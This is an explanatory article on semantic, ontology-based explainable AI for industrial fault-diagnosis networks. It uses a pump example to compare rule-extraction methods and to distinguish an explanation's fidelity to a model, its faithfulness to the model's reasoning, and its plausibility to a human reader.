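# Explainable AI for industrial systems: semantic representations of deep learning models and what they offer engineers

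## Industrial predictions, ontologies and what counts as a faithful explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies methods for showing people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. In industry, the model is often a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers that are set by training on examples. Factories, refineries and power companies run these networks on sensor data to find faults and plan maintenance. A network returns a label or a number that doesn't refer to a shaft, a seal or a repair job. One group of XAI methods tries to connect the output to such things through an ontology, a formal vocabulary of machines, parts, faults and processes. The explanation is then written in terms that engineers already use and that a computer can reason over.

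### What the networks predict

Most industrial networks of this kind perform one of four tasks. In fault diagnosis, the network takes a stretch of sensor readings and outputs a score for each fault on a fixed list, so it can only identify faults on that list. Anomaly detection doesn't need a list of faults. Engineers usually train the network on recordings of healthy machines, often by making it compress and reconstruct each recording, and they treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of trouble. The output is a single number, which triggers an alarm if it crosses a threshold but doesn't identify what is wrong with the machine.

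Quality prediction uses process settings and production readings, such as the temperature and pressure in a moulding machine, to estimate a property of the product that would otherwise require an inspection station. The property may be thickness, strength, or whether the product passes or fails. Remaining useful life (RUL) estimation uses a machine's history to predict how long it can still run before it fails, in hours or operating cycles. Training examples for RUL are scarce because most plants replace parts before they break.

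### One pump, one alarm

Take a centrifugal pump with the tag P101, which an electric motor drives through a coupling. It has a vibration sensor on a bearing housing, a current sensor on the motor supply and a thermometer in the bearing oil. Once a minute a diagnosis network receives one second of data: 10,000 vibration readings, 10,000 current readings and one oil temperature, 20,001 numbers in all. The last layer of the network produces four raw scores, z₁ to z₄, and the softmax function turns them into four outputs that add up to 1:

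p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

This morning the outputs are 0.60 for "bearing fault", 0.25 for "healthy", 0.10 for "misaligned coupling" and 0.05 for "damaged impeller". The control room screen shows "bearing fault, 0.60".

A score of 0.60 for a bearing fault can be read as a 60% chance of that fault only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of recordings that score near 0.60 come from pumps with a bad bearing. Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration.

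Even a well-calibrated output of 0.60 does not show the maintenance engineer which of P101's four bearings, two in the motor and two in the pump, the prediction concerns. It includes no reason that the engineer could check against last month's inspection. The engineer must still decide whether to grease the bearing today, order a spare for the planned stop in three weeks, or shut the pump down now.

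A human vibration analyst would have a reason to offer. When a ball rolls over a damaged spot on the outer race, the fixed outer ring of the bearing, it makes a small impact. The impacts repeat at a rate that follows from the geometry:

f = (n/2) · f_s · (1 − (d/D) · cos φ)

Here n is the number of balls, f_s the shaft speed, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle on which the balls run, and φ the contact angle. With nine balls, a shaft turning 25 times a second, d/D = 0.2 and φ = 0, the result is 90 impacts a second. A 90 hertz peak in P101's vibration is therefore evidence of a worn outer race specifically. The network may not use that peak, however, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from determining whether it does.

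### A five-line ontology

An ontology, as Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, define it, is a collection of axioms in a logical language that fix the intended meaning of the terms in a domain. Five lines are enough to show one at work on the pump:

```
WornBearing ⊑ Bearing
PumpWithBearingFault ≡ Pump ⊓ ∃hasPart.WornBearing
Pump(P101)
hasPart(P101, B2)
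WornBearing(B2)
```

Bearing, WornBearing, Pump and PumpWithBearingFault are classes, or kinds of thing. (Pump covers the whole set here, motor included.) hasPart is a property, which in this field means a relation between two things. The sign ⊑ means "is a kind of", ≡ means "is exactly", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "at least one". So every worn bearing is a bearing, and a pump with a bearing fault is exactly a pump that has at least one worn bearing among its parts. These two axioms hold for all pumps, not just P101, and form the TBox, or terminological part. The other three lines state facts about particular things: P101 is a pump, B2 is one of its parts, and B2 is worn. They form the ABox, or assertional part. *Combining Machine Learning and Ontology* (Ghidalia, Bertaux and colleagues, 2024), a review of 128 studies, describes the two parts as general laws and specific facts.

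A program called a reasoner can now derive statements that nobody wrote down, such as that B2 is a bearing and that P101 belongs to the class PumpWithBearingFault. The conclusion about P101 follows from the definition of that class and the three facts, without the axiom that worn bearings are bearings. Logicians call a minimal set of statements sufficient for a conclusion a justification, and some of the methods in later sections give the engineer a justification as the explanation. Ghidalia and colleagues describe neural networks as working in the opposite direction, since machine learning derives a general pattern from many cases, while an ontology applies general knowledge to a case.

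The notation comes from description logic, a family of logics that limit what can be expressed so that reasoning stays feasible. The five lines need only "and" and "at least one", so they fit within EL, a lightweight description logic. Confalonieri and Guizzardi note that reasoning in EL takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the ontology's size. Richer logics capture more meaning, but reasoning in them can be too slow to use or can miss valid conclusions. Ontologies are usually written and stored in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard whose semantics come from description logic. Engineers can add if-then rules to an OWL ontology in a companion language, SWRL.

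Hodkiewicz and Neumann's *Ontology-based Interoperability for Industrial Data*, a draft that feeds into an ISO standard, describes three main functions of OWL reasoners: checking an ontology for contradictions, working out which classes fall under which, and inferring new facts. Hodkiewicz, Low and colleagues (2020) give an example where checking would help. Engineers now verify failure codes in maintenance records by hand, although some combinations are impossible, such as a fan belt with an electric short. A reasoner could flag that record if the ontology had one axiom stating that only electrical items can short and another stating that no fan belt is an electrical item. The same axioms would flag this mistake in a neural network's output.

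OWL treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. This open-world assumption surprises people who are used to databases. If the line stating that B2 is worn is deleted, the reasoner no longer infers anything about a fault in P101, but it does not infer that B2 is sound. For data that must be complete, Hodkiewicz and Neumann recommend a second language, SHACL, which validates records under the opposite assumption. In their example, a SHACL check requires a motor's mass to be in kilograms and to have at least one numerical value.

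A collection of thousands or millions of such facts is usually called a knowledge graph. Each thing is a node and each relation is a link, so P101 connects to B2 through hasPart, and B2 might connect to a supplier, a spare in the warehouse and a work order from last March. In an industrial knowledge graph, the ontology usually supplies the classes and relations, and the graph contains the facts about the plant. Confalonieri and Guizzardi credit Google's 2012 Knowledge Graph with much of the renewed interest in ontologies.

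### Industrial ontologies now in use

A plant does not have to invent its own vocabulary. The Industrial Ontology Foundry (IOF), part of a non-profit standards organisation, publishes a free suite of ontologies for manufacturing. Release 202603 has 999 classes, up from 427 in the previous release, and 158 properties. The *IOF Ontology Browser* describes the suite's layers. The bottom layer is the Basic Formal Ontology, a very general scheme that separates things that persist, such as a pump, from things that happen, such as a failure. A core layer adds terms common to manufacturing, and domain ontologies extend the core to maintenance, supply chains, production planning and other fields.

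For P101, the maintenance layer is the most relevant. Hodkiewicz, Woods and colleagues built it from four published use cases, one of which drew on more than 800,000 maintenance work orders (*IOF-MAINT*, 2024). They kept the 20 classes that recurred across the use cases or seemed central to maintenance. In the Industrial Ontology Foundry's *Maintenance Ontology*, these include failure event, failure effect, required function and maintenance strategy, along with the states an item can be in. Some have full logical definitions. According to the *failed state* entry, an item moves into that state from an operating or degraded state through a failure event.

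A pump that still delivers water on a worn bearing would count as degraded, but a reasoner could not infer this from the Industrial Ontology Foundry (IOF) entry for *degraded state*. The entry describes reduced but acceptable performance and gives a small crack and a partial blockage as examples, but it contains no conditions for concluding that an item is degraded. The IOF explains a similar gap for the operating state in *Changes in Maintenance Ontology*, noting that a machine's state generally comes from outside the ontology, through analytics, other reasoning or reports from the control system. No axiom leads from 20,001 sensor readings to "B2 is worn", so a technician, a threshold or a neural network has to supply that statement before the reasoner can draw conclusions from it.

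The other large effort is the Industrial Data Ontology (IDO), an upper ontology. According to ISO's *Automation systems and integration*, it covers equipment and process data across the whole life of a plant. ISO moved it to the final-draft stage, the last before publication, on 3 June 2026. Its backers want it to link the equipment catalogues engineers already use. Hodkiewicz and Neumann name CFIHOS, ECLASS, ISO 15926-4 and the IEC's Common Data Dictionary, none of which currently complies with IDO. Olaszi (2025) reports in *Major industrial data model semantics analysis* that CFIHOS, a specification from an association of 82 companies, has over 2,000 classes of plant items and over 10,000 properties. The report also models a pump under IDO, with its tag number and upper limit for design pressure, and gives a definition in the style of ISO 15926: a centrifugal pump is "a pump that uses a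 rotating impeller to increase fluid pressure".

For the sensors on P101, the usual choice is the W3C's Semantic Sensor Network ontology with its core module SOSA, which has classes for sensors, observations and the properties they measure. The W3C is revising the ontology, but the current Recommendation remains in force. W3C's *Semantic Sensor Network Ontology* (2025) is a working draft of a new edition, and Moreira de Sousa (2026) announced in *SOSA/SSN 2.0 first working draft* on 2 September 2026 that the W3C had published a first draft of version 2 the week before. Some research ontologies are also close to the pump problem. *Special Issue on Semantic Web for Industrial Engineering* covers COInd4, a condition-monitoring ontology that combines live sensor data with process knowledge to detect situations that lead to failures and rank them by severity.

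All these vocabularies overlap, but they do not match. Olaszi found that only 6% of the instrument classes in ISO 15926-4 and IEC 61987, two standards for much the same equipment, correspond exactly, so an explanation in the terms of one may not translate exactly into the other. *Special Issue on Semantic Web for Industrial Engineering*, written by ontology engineers, acknowledges frequent complaints that ontologies are not worth the effort, that new ones keep appearing although the point was to share one, and that there is no standard benchmark for a good ontology. It largely accepts the last complaint. The lack of a benchmark is a practical worry for explanation because an error in the ontology becomes an error in every explanation that uses it.

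### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the screen for P101 now also shows the sentence "Bearing fault, because the outer race of B2 is worn." Such a sentence can be good in several ways, and papers on XAI often don't distinguish between them.

Fidelity applies when the explanation is itself a model that makes predictions, such as a set of rules. This model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a language-processing paper whose definitions many other fields have adopted, describes fidelity as accuracy measured against the model's decisions instead of the true answers. Fidelity is easy to compute but also easy to inflate. If the network labels 950 of 1,000 recordings "healthy" and 50 "bearing fault", a surrogate that always answers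 "healthy" has a fidelity of 0.95 but explains none of the fault labels.

An explanation with high fidelity to a model can also be wrong about the machine. In the regression experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), simple linear surrogates closely reproduced a network's outputs but predicted the real data less accurately than the network did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogates captured the network's general behaviour but missed the part that made its predictions more accurate.

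More seriously, two models can give the same answers but reach them differently. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models the same yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. The median agreement between pairs of models (squared correlation, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. The gap narrowed when they compared only questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed where both models were right, so some of the agreement on answers reflected little more than shared correct answers. These figures will not carry over to a vibration classifier, but the risk does, because there are a great many ways to get from 20,001 numbers to one of four labels, such as "bearing fault".

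Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. For a neural network monitoring a pump, "reasoning" can only mean the computation from input to output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

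The sentence about B2 can describe the pump correctly but misstate why the network produced its output. Suppose the plant recorded its healthy pumps in winter and its bearing faults in summer. Oil temperature then separates the two groups in the training data almost perfectly, and the network learns to rely on it. Today the oil is warm and B2 has a worn outer race. The network outputs 0.60 for "bearing fault", the screen gives the worn race as the reason, and a technician opens the housing and finds the damage. But if an engineer feeds the network the same recording with a winter oil temperature, the output falls to 0.15. If the engineer keeps the warm oil and substitutes the vibration of a healthy pump, it stays at 0.58. The output therefore hardly depends on the race. The network will miss a failing bearing in winter and raise a false alarm on a healthy one in hot weather.

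According to a definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), faithfulness should not be confused with a correct argument for the task, because the correct argument does not depend on how the model decides. The ontology makes this confusion easier. Once "B2 is worn" is in the ABox, the derivation that P101 has a bearing fault is logically valid, even if the network picked its label at random.

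The technician's inspection confirms the diagnosis but doesn't test the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Their judgments measure plausibility instead. Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about what the model computed.

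If a faithful explanation had named the oil temperature, an experienced engineer might well have made the opposite mistake and dismissed the explanation method as broken. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that people cannot reliably tell whether a strange explanation comes from a faulty method or a flawed model. It also reports that faithfulness and plausibility need not go together.

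Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find some input on which a given method fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which task and on which inputs. An explanation method for P101 might do well at steady load and badly during start-up. Faithfulness is harder to quantify than fidelity. Swapping the oil temperature is one of several tests, which rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem for language models because conclusions vary with the task and the model.

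### Where meaning can be attached

The network contains only numbers, so any semantic explanation has to link them to concepts such as "bearing" that the engineer knows and the ontology includes. There are four places to make this link.

| Place | What a method does there, on P101 | How the explanation can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | Trains a surrogate, such as a set of rules in ontology terms, to reproduce the network's labels | The rules reach the same label by another route |
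| Activations, the numbers that internal units produce | Trains a small classifier to predict "worn outer race" from those numbers | The information is present in the activations but has no effect on the output |
| Architecture | Makes the network predict named concepts such as "worn outer race" before it computes the fault label from them | The number under the name carries other information too, such as oil temperature |
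| Scores or results | Links the label, or a score for how much each sensor contributed, to facts in a knowledge graph | The graph adds true facts about the pump that the network never used |

Confalonieri and Guizzardi distinguish more broadly between explanations after the fact, which approximate a finished network with something readable, and hybrid systems, which combine symbolic knowledge with learning from the start. Building concepts into the architecture is the clearest hybrid case in the table. It looks like the safest choice for an engineer who needs faithful explanations, because the named concepts are a step in the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg would still ask for evidence that such a model is "inherently interpretable", as they would for any other claim. They point to attention, a component of language models that many researchers treated as a built-in explanation until later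 experiments cast doubt on that view.

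## Approximating a network with ontology rules

An engineer can build a surrogate without seeing inside the network, by submitting readings, recording the labels it returns and training the surrogate on both. *Explainable AI for Industry 4.0* (Terziyan and Vitko, 2022) combines this technique with an ontology for industrial use. Terziyan and Vitko imagine companies that own machines of the same type and have each trained a diagnostic model on their own data. Each company offers its model as a service, but outsiders cannot see the data or the model's internals. They use the service's outputs to train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in a label, and then turn the tree into if-then rules in ontology terms.

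### Choosing the queries

A tree needs labelled examples, and since the original data are unavailable, the method must generate new ones. It starts with a boundary around the readings of interest, usually a sphere or a box with a minimum and maximum value for each attribute. A data scientist can set the boundary by hand or take the smallest shape that encloses the available samples. A component called the Ignorance Explorer then looks for the largest void, an empty sphere that either is centred on the boundary and touches at least one labelled sample, or lies wholly inside the boundary and touches two samples with different labels. The method submits the centre of this void to the network, stores the label and searches again. It stops when the radius of the largest void falls below a chosen minimum.

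Suppose oil temperature is the only attribute, it ranges from 20 to 80 °C, and the network has labelled 30 °C "healthy" and 70 °C "bearing fault". The largest void is centred on 50 °C, with a radius of 20 °C. If the network also labels 50 °C "healthy", the label must change somewhere between 50 and 70 °C, and the next query in that stretch is 60 °C. Each such query halves the interval, so the search closes in on the network's threshold quickly. But it never returns to the stretch between 30 and 50 °C, because both ends have the same label. If the network output "misaligned coupling" around 40 °C, the tree would have no rule for it.

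Terziyan and Vitko illustrate the purpose of the queries with 20 samples, ten Black and ten Grey, that have two attributes, X and Y. A neural network trained on them separates the colours with a smooth curve. A decision tree trained on the same samples has six rules, two for Black and four for Grey. Each rule covers a rectangle, because every test in the tree compares one attribute with one threshold. The network and the tree give different labels in the areas between the curve and the edges of the rectangles. Terziyan and Vitko propose adding samples from those areas, labelled by the network, and retraining the tree so that its edges follow the curve more closely. They assume here that the network is an ideal classifier, so every disagreement counts as an error by the tree.

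Generated queries can separate conditions that almost always occur together in old recordings. In the plant that recorded its healthy pumps in winter and its bearing faults in summer, those conditions are warm oil and a worn outer race, so a tree could imitate the network on the recordings by testing either one. When a query combines cold oil with the vibration of a worn race, the network doesn't label it "bearing fault", so a tree trained on that answer has to test the oil temperature. However, some queries describe readings no pump can produce, such as heavy bearing vibration with the motor switched off. The network's labels for these are close to arbitrary, and the tree uses up branches reproducing them.

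The search is also slow. Terziyan and Vitko give the time to find the largest void as O(n³d) for n samples with d attributes, so doubling the number of samples makes the search eight times as long. The number of attributes is a worse problem, because their industrial data had 100 to 150. Splitting each of 100 attributes into just a low half and a high half divides the box into 2¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 10³⁰, and any practical number of queries leaves nearly all of them empty. Terziyan and Vitko do not report how many queries they made on these data, or how large the remaining voids were when they stopped.

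### From branches to SWRL rules

A branch of a finished tree is a list of tests followed by a label, which is already the shape of a rule in SWRL, the companion language to OWL. According to *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a SWRL rule consists of a condition part and a conclusion part, each made up of statements joined by "and". Thresholds enter through SWRL's built-ins, ready-made functions for comparison, arithmetic and text. *Reasoning-supported Robustness Validation of Automotive E/E Components* (2026), for instance, proposes them for recalculating values as they pass from one car component to another. If the network for P101 relies on oil temperature, one branch of its surrogate might become this rule:

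```
Pump(?p) ∧ oilTemperature(?p, ?t) ∧ swrlb:greaterThan(?t, 55)
    → PumpWithBearingFault(?p)
```

The variable ?p stands for any pump and ?t for its oil temperature in degrees Celsius, so one rule covers every pump in the plant. In simpler logics without variables, engineers have to repeat the rule for every machine, according to the review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026).

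Terziyan and Vitko automated the translation with a plugin for Protégé, an ontology editor. The plugin works on a class with subclasses that do not overlap, such as Pump with one subclass for each diagnosis. It collects the samples in each subclass and their numerical properties, sends them to C4.5, a standard algorithm for learning decision trees, and writes the resulting tree as SWRL rules. When a new pump appears in the parent class, the rules assign it to a subclass.

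The five-line ontology defines PumpWithBearingFault as a pump with a worn bearing, so once the rule above puts P101 in that class, the reasoner infers that P101 has a worn bearing, even though the only evidence is warm oil. A safer rule would put P101 in a separate class, perhaps PumpLabelledBearingFault, which records the network output that the rule predicts and implies nothing about the pump's parts.

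The rules and the network also handle missing data differently, because the rules follow the open-world assumption. A SWRL rule fires only if all its conditions hold. If the oil thermometer fails and P101 has no temperature in the ABox, the rule does not fire, and the reasoner concludes neither that the pump is faulty nor that it is healthy. The network requires a number for every input, so the monitoring software fills in the missing temperature and the screen shows a label as usual.

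Rules in engineering terms also need named inputs. Terziyan and Vitko's procedure requires each attribute to be a numerical feature of the machine, and they exclude images for now because individual pixel values mean nothing. The same objection applies to raw vibration. A rule about the 4,317th reading in P101's recording would be useless to an engineer, so the tree would have to use computed features such as the height of the 90 hertz peak. But many different recordings share the same peak height, and someone would have to construct a recording with that height before the network could label the query.

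The method works only for classification, so it cannot explain an estimate of remaining useful life. Terziyan and Vitko give two reasons for this limit. A decision tree can predict only values within the range of its training data, and Pellet, the reasoner that runs their rules, has difficulty replacing one numerical value with another under the open-world assumption.

Other languages could express the same rules. *Semantic AI for Future Industries*, a follow-up from Terziyan's university, the University of Jyväskylä, translates SWRL rules into SPARQL, a query language for knowledge graphs. It includes experiments with a tree of depth three on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. A W3C working group has also proposed SRL, a rule language for the SHACL family. *Does SRL Pave the Road to Explainable Reasoning?* (2026) describes it as the first W3C-backed specification for rules over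 knowledge-graph data, after years in which every rule engine had its own dialect.

### Why accuracy does not settle fidelity

Terziyan and Vitko applied their method to data that earlier projects had collected from paper machines, power networks and other equipment. Those projects had used experts' rules, Bayesian networks and decision trees, which classified about 75–85% of cases correctly. Deep networks trained on the same data reached 85–97%. Terziyan and Vitko then converted the networks into SWRL rules and concluded that such a conversion involves no essential loss of accuracy. However, they report neither the rules' accuracy nor their fidelity to the networks, so it is unclear how much of the networks' improvement the rules kept.

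An accuracy figure for the rules would help, but it would not show how well they match the network. Take a two-class task with 1,000 recordings, a network that labels 950 of them correctly and a surrogate that labels 900 correctly. If the network's 50 errors are all among the surrogate's 100, the two models differ on 50 recordings and agree on 95%. If they never make an error on the same recording, they differ on 150 and agree on only 85%. Errors that fall independently of each other give an expected agreement of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. For any accuracies a and b that add up to at least 1,

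a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

so two models that are both 90% accurate can still disagree on a fifth of all inputs.

Researchers still infer fidelity from accuracy. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which rewrites a trained network as a logic program, reports rule accuracies of up to 94% and says that their closeness to the network's accuracy demonstrates high fidelity. It also reports that a competing method, ECLAIRE, produced rules that were 99.5% accurate on one split of the data and about 65% accurate on another, a difference that an average would hide.

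When most recordings are healthy, a tree can also have high overall fidelity despite a poor fault rule. For example, it might agree with the network on 99% of the 950 recordings in its "healthy" leaves but only 60% of the 50 in its "bearing fault" leaf, for an overall fidelity of 97%. *ReasonX* (2026) defines fidelity separately for each leaf, as the estimated probability that the network gives the same label as the leaf. A control room display could show this estimate next to the rule.

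### Merging rules from several plants

Terziyan and Vitko wanted rules partly because rules are easier to combine than networks. Three plants with the same type of pump may have networks with different inputs and layers, and no simple way to join them. If the plants extract SWRL rules that use the same ontology, a single reasoner can load all three sets. A plant that has never had a damaged impeller can then use rules from one that has, without either plant sharing its sensor recordings. Terziyan and Vitko built this into UBIWARE, their software platform for connected devices, and describe it as a special kind of federated learning, in which several owners train a joint model without pooling their data.

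Rules from different plants will sometimes conflict. SWRL cannot withdraw a conclusion, so two conflicting rules would place P101 in two subclasses that cannot overlap, and the reasoner would report a contradiction. The platform therefore gives each rule a reputation, meaning its expected performance in a particular region of the input space, and applies the rule with the best reputation there.

Choosing rules by reputation can improve the diagnosis, but the merged rules no longer represent any one network. Suppose pump P101 is in plant B, whose network relies on oil temperature, while plant A's network responds to the 90 hertz peak. On a cold morning with a worn bearing race, plant B's network outputs "healthy". The merged rules give "bearing fault", because plant A's rule has the better reputation in that region. This answer is right about the pump but contradicts the output it is supposed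 to explain. A rule's reputation depends on how well it matches the machine's actual condition, not the network's output, so selecting rules by reputation can lower fidelity to each of the original networks. The merged set is a new classifier and needs its own tests, which Terziyan and Vitko do not report. In later work they built class taxonomies into the networks instead.

### TREPAN and the ontology-guided tree

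Querying a network to grow a decision tree is much older than its industrial use. Craven and Shavlik introduced the TREPAN algorithm in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Ordinary tree learners choose their lowest splits using only a few examples, because each split divides the data. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to a node and using the network to label them. In their experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split.

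TREPAN draws the value of each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data. Its queries therefore contain realistic individual readings, although the combinations may still be impossible. It also decides where to extend the tree by calculating a priority for each node:

priority = (share of inputs that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node)

A "healthy" node that receives 40% of inputs with a fidelity of 0.95 has a priority of 0.02. A fault node that receives 2% of inputs with a fidelity of 0.50 has a priority of only 0.01, so it is expanded later, even though it disagrees with the network on half of its inputs. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 internal nodes. With such a limit, a tree may reach its maximum size before it includes the tests needed to identify a rare fault.

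A node in TREPAN can test several conditions and require only some of them to hold, such as at least two of a high 90 hertz peak, warm oil and a rising motor current. Engineers will recognise this form from troubleshooting checklists. It is cumbersome to write in SWRL, which needs a separate rule for each sufficient combination. A two-of-three test takes three rules, and a five-of-ten test takes 252.

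Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy and fidelity on held-out data from four tasks:

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

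On real data from the promoter task, the tree is only three percentage points less accurate than the network, yet the two disagree on one example in seven. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 81% of examples, so the measured 85.7% is only modestly better than the agreement between two unrelated models of the same accuracy.

In all four tasks, the trees extracted from networks were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned directly from the data. For protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN tree had 10 internal nodes, while the C4.5 tree had 155. This suggests that a surrogate tree could also replace the network in a plant that can accept losing a few percentage points of accuracy. Fidelity to the network would then no longer matter, because the tree's rules would raise the alarm.

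Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, modified TREPAN so that an ontology influences which features the tree tests. They expected people to find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones. TREPAN normally chooses splits by information gain, a measure of how well a test separates the labels. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, multiplies the gain of a feature X by 1 − IC(X), where IC is the information content of the matching concept:

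IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

The count under X includes X itself and the empty concept. In the paper's small loan ontology with 13 concepts, LoanApplicant has a count of 2 and an IC of 0.73, so a feature tied to it would keep only 27% of its information gain. A feature with no concept in the ontology gets a gain of zero, so the tree never uses it.

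This preference may favor the wrong features for a maintenance engineer. In an ontology of 100 concepts, if Temperature has a count of 10 and OuterRacePeak a count of 2, their weights are 0.50 and 0.15. Even if OuterRacePeak separates the network's labels twice as well, with a gain of 0.6 against 0.3, its weighted gain is 0.09, while Temperature's is 0.15. The tree therefore tests Temperature, although a vibration analyst would rather see a test on OuterRacePeak.

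Leaving features out is more serious. In the loan example, the ontology had no concepts for credit history and education, so the guided tree could not test either, however heavily the network weighted them. It tested gender first because Gender was a more general concept than being married or self-employed. Fidelity barely changed, which shows that trees with different tests can match a network almost equally well. Averaged over trees of three sizes, fidelity for loans was 92.7% without the ontology and 92.6% with it, and for heart disease it was 89.2% without and 88.2% with.

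Confalonieri and colleagues then tested how well people could use the trees. Their 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers; 28 had a PhD and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees. Each participant worked with either loan trees or heart-disease trees and did not know which ones had been built using the ontology.

| Task | Correct answers, TREPAN | Correct answers, with ontology | Mean time, TREPAN | Mean time, with ontology |
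|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case with the tree | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement about the tree | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find an action that would change the result | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

Participants also felt more confident with the guided trees and rated them easier to understand. The advantage remained when Confalonieri and colleagues controlled for the size and branching of the trees, so it doesn't come only from simpler diagrams. This is good evidence that an ontology can make a tree easier to read. But answers counted as correct if they matched the tree, so a participant could answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the network. For example, a loan applicant might never learn that credit history affected the decision. The results also don't carry over directly to a control room, because none of the tasks involved machines.

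### Fidelity and size in recent rule extraction

A larger tree can follow a network more closely, but beyond a few dozen rules nobody will read it. Recent work measures both sides of this trade. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, compared six ways of extracting rules from neural networks on eight public datasets. CORTEX, their own method, grows a decision tree that treats errors on rare classes as more costly, which suits fault data. These are their averages over 100 runs on a credit-rating dataset, for networks with two hidden layers:

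| Method | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decision tree | 100% | 38 | 6.9 |
| CORTEX | 87.5% | 12 | 4.4 |
| C4.5-PANE | 86.2% | 205 | 9.0 |
| TREPAN | 83.2% | 1,515 | 19.3 |
| REFNE | 65.1% | 570 | 1.9 |
| RxREN | 33.1% | 2 | 9.5 |

The plain tree scored 100% on all eight datasets, but Kopanja and colleagues fitted the surrogates to the test data and the network's predictions for them, so a tree with enough branches could memorise the labels. The fidelity figures therefore measure how well each method fits the recordings it was fitted to, whereas an engineer needs to know how well it would fit new ones. TREPAN produced between 1,505 and 1,530 rules on every dataset, although the datasets have between 2 and 29 classes, which suggests that the number of rules depends more on the software's settings than on the networks. Craven and Shavlik's own trees were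 much smaller, with at most 15 internal nodes.

CORTEX's 12 rules are still a useful reference point. They fit on one page, but they fail to reproduce the network's label in one case in eight, even among the cases used to build them.

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) produces smaller rule sets by using the network's internal units. The method finds the units that respond most selectively to each class, treats each as on or off, and learns rules over these states. It then describes each unit's state in terms of the inputs. On the MAGIC benchmark, it reached a fidelity of 90.8% with 6 rules. Two other methods that use the network's internals, CGXPLAIN and ECLAIRE, reached 91.5% with about 7 rules and 87.4% with 392, respectively. C5.0, a successor of C4.5 that uses only the network's inputs and outputs, reached 85.4% with 58 rules.

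The gap was far wider on XOR, an artificial task in which the label depends on whether two inputs are on the same side of their thresholds. C5.0 produced a single rule with a fidelity of 53%, while NEUROLOGIC reached 90% with about 11 rules. Neither input predicts the label by itself, so a learner that chooses one test at a time has no good first test. The same can happen in machines where, for example, a high motor current may be normal when a valve is open and abnormal when it is closed, with the reverse true of a low current.

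Curved boundaries are hard to approximate even without such interactions. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) studied local surrogates, which imitate a network only near one input. As the networks became more complex, trees with gradual splits kept a high fidelity, while ordinary trees fell behind because their straight cuts along single attributes could not follow the networks' curves. However, SWRL conditions need sharp thresholds, which gradual splits lack.

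Some loss of fidelity comes from the rules' vocabulary. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from networks that classify graph nodes, attributes every disagreement between the rules and the network to either information the rules' terms leave out or the limit on tree size. Both causes also apply to ontology rules. An engineer can relax the size limit and measure the gain in fidelity. If fidelity stays low even for a large tree, the ontology probably lacks a term for something the network uses.

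Full equivalence is possible for some other models. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, into a single tree of minimal size with exactly the same outputs. A forest already consists of tests and thresholds, so its branches can also become rules without a surrogate. In *Knowledge-driven Artificial Intelligence in Steelmaking*, Beden (2023) used rules to run a random forest over an ontology of steel cold rolling. Domain experts at Tata Steel helped validate the work and contributed their own knowledge. Where exact rules matter more than the last few points of accuracy, a forest may suit a plant better than a network with a surrogate.

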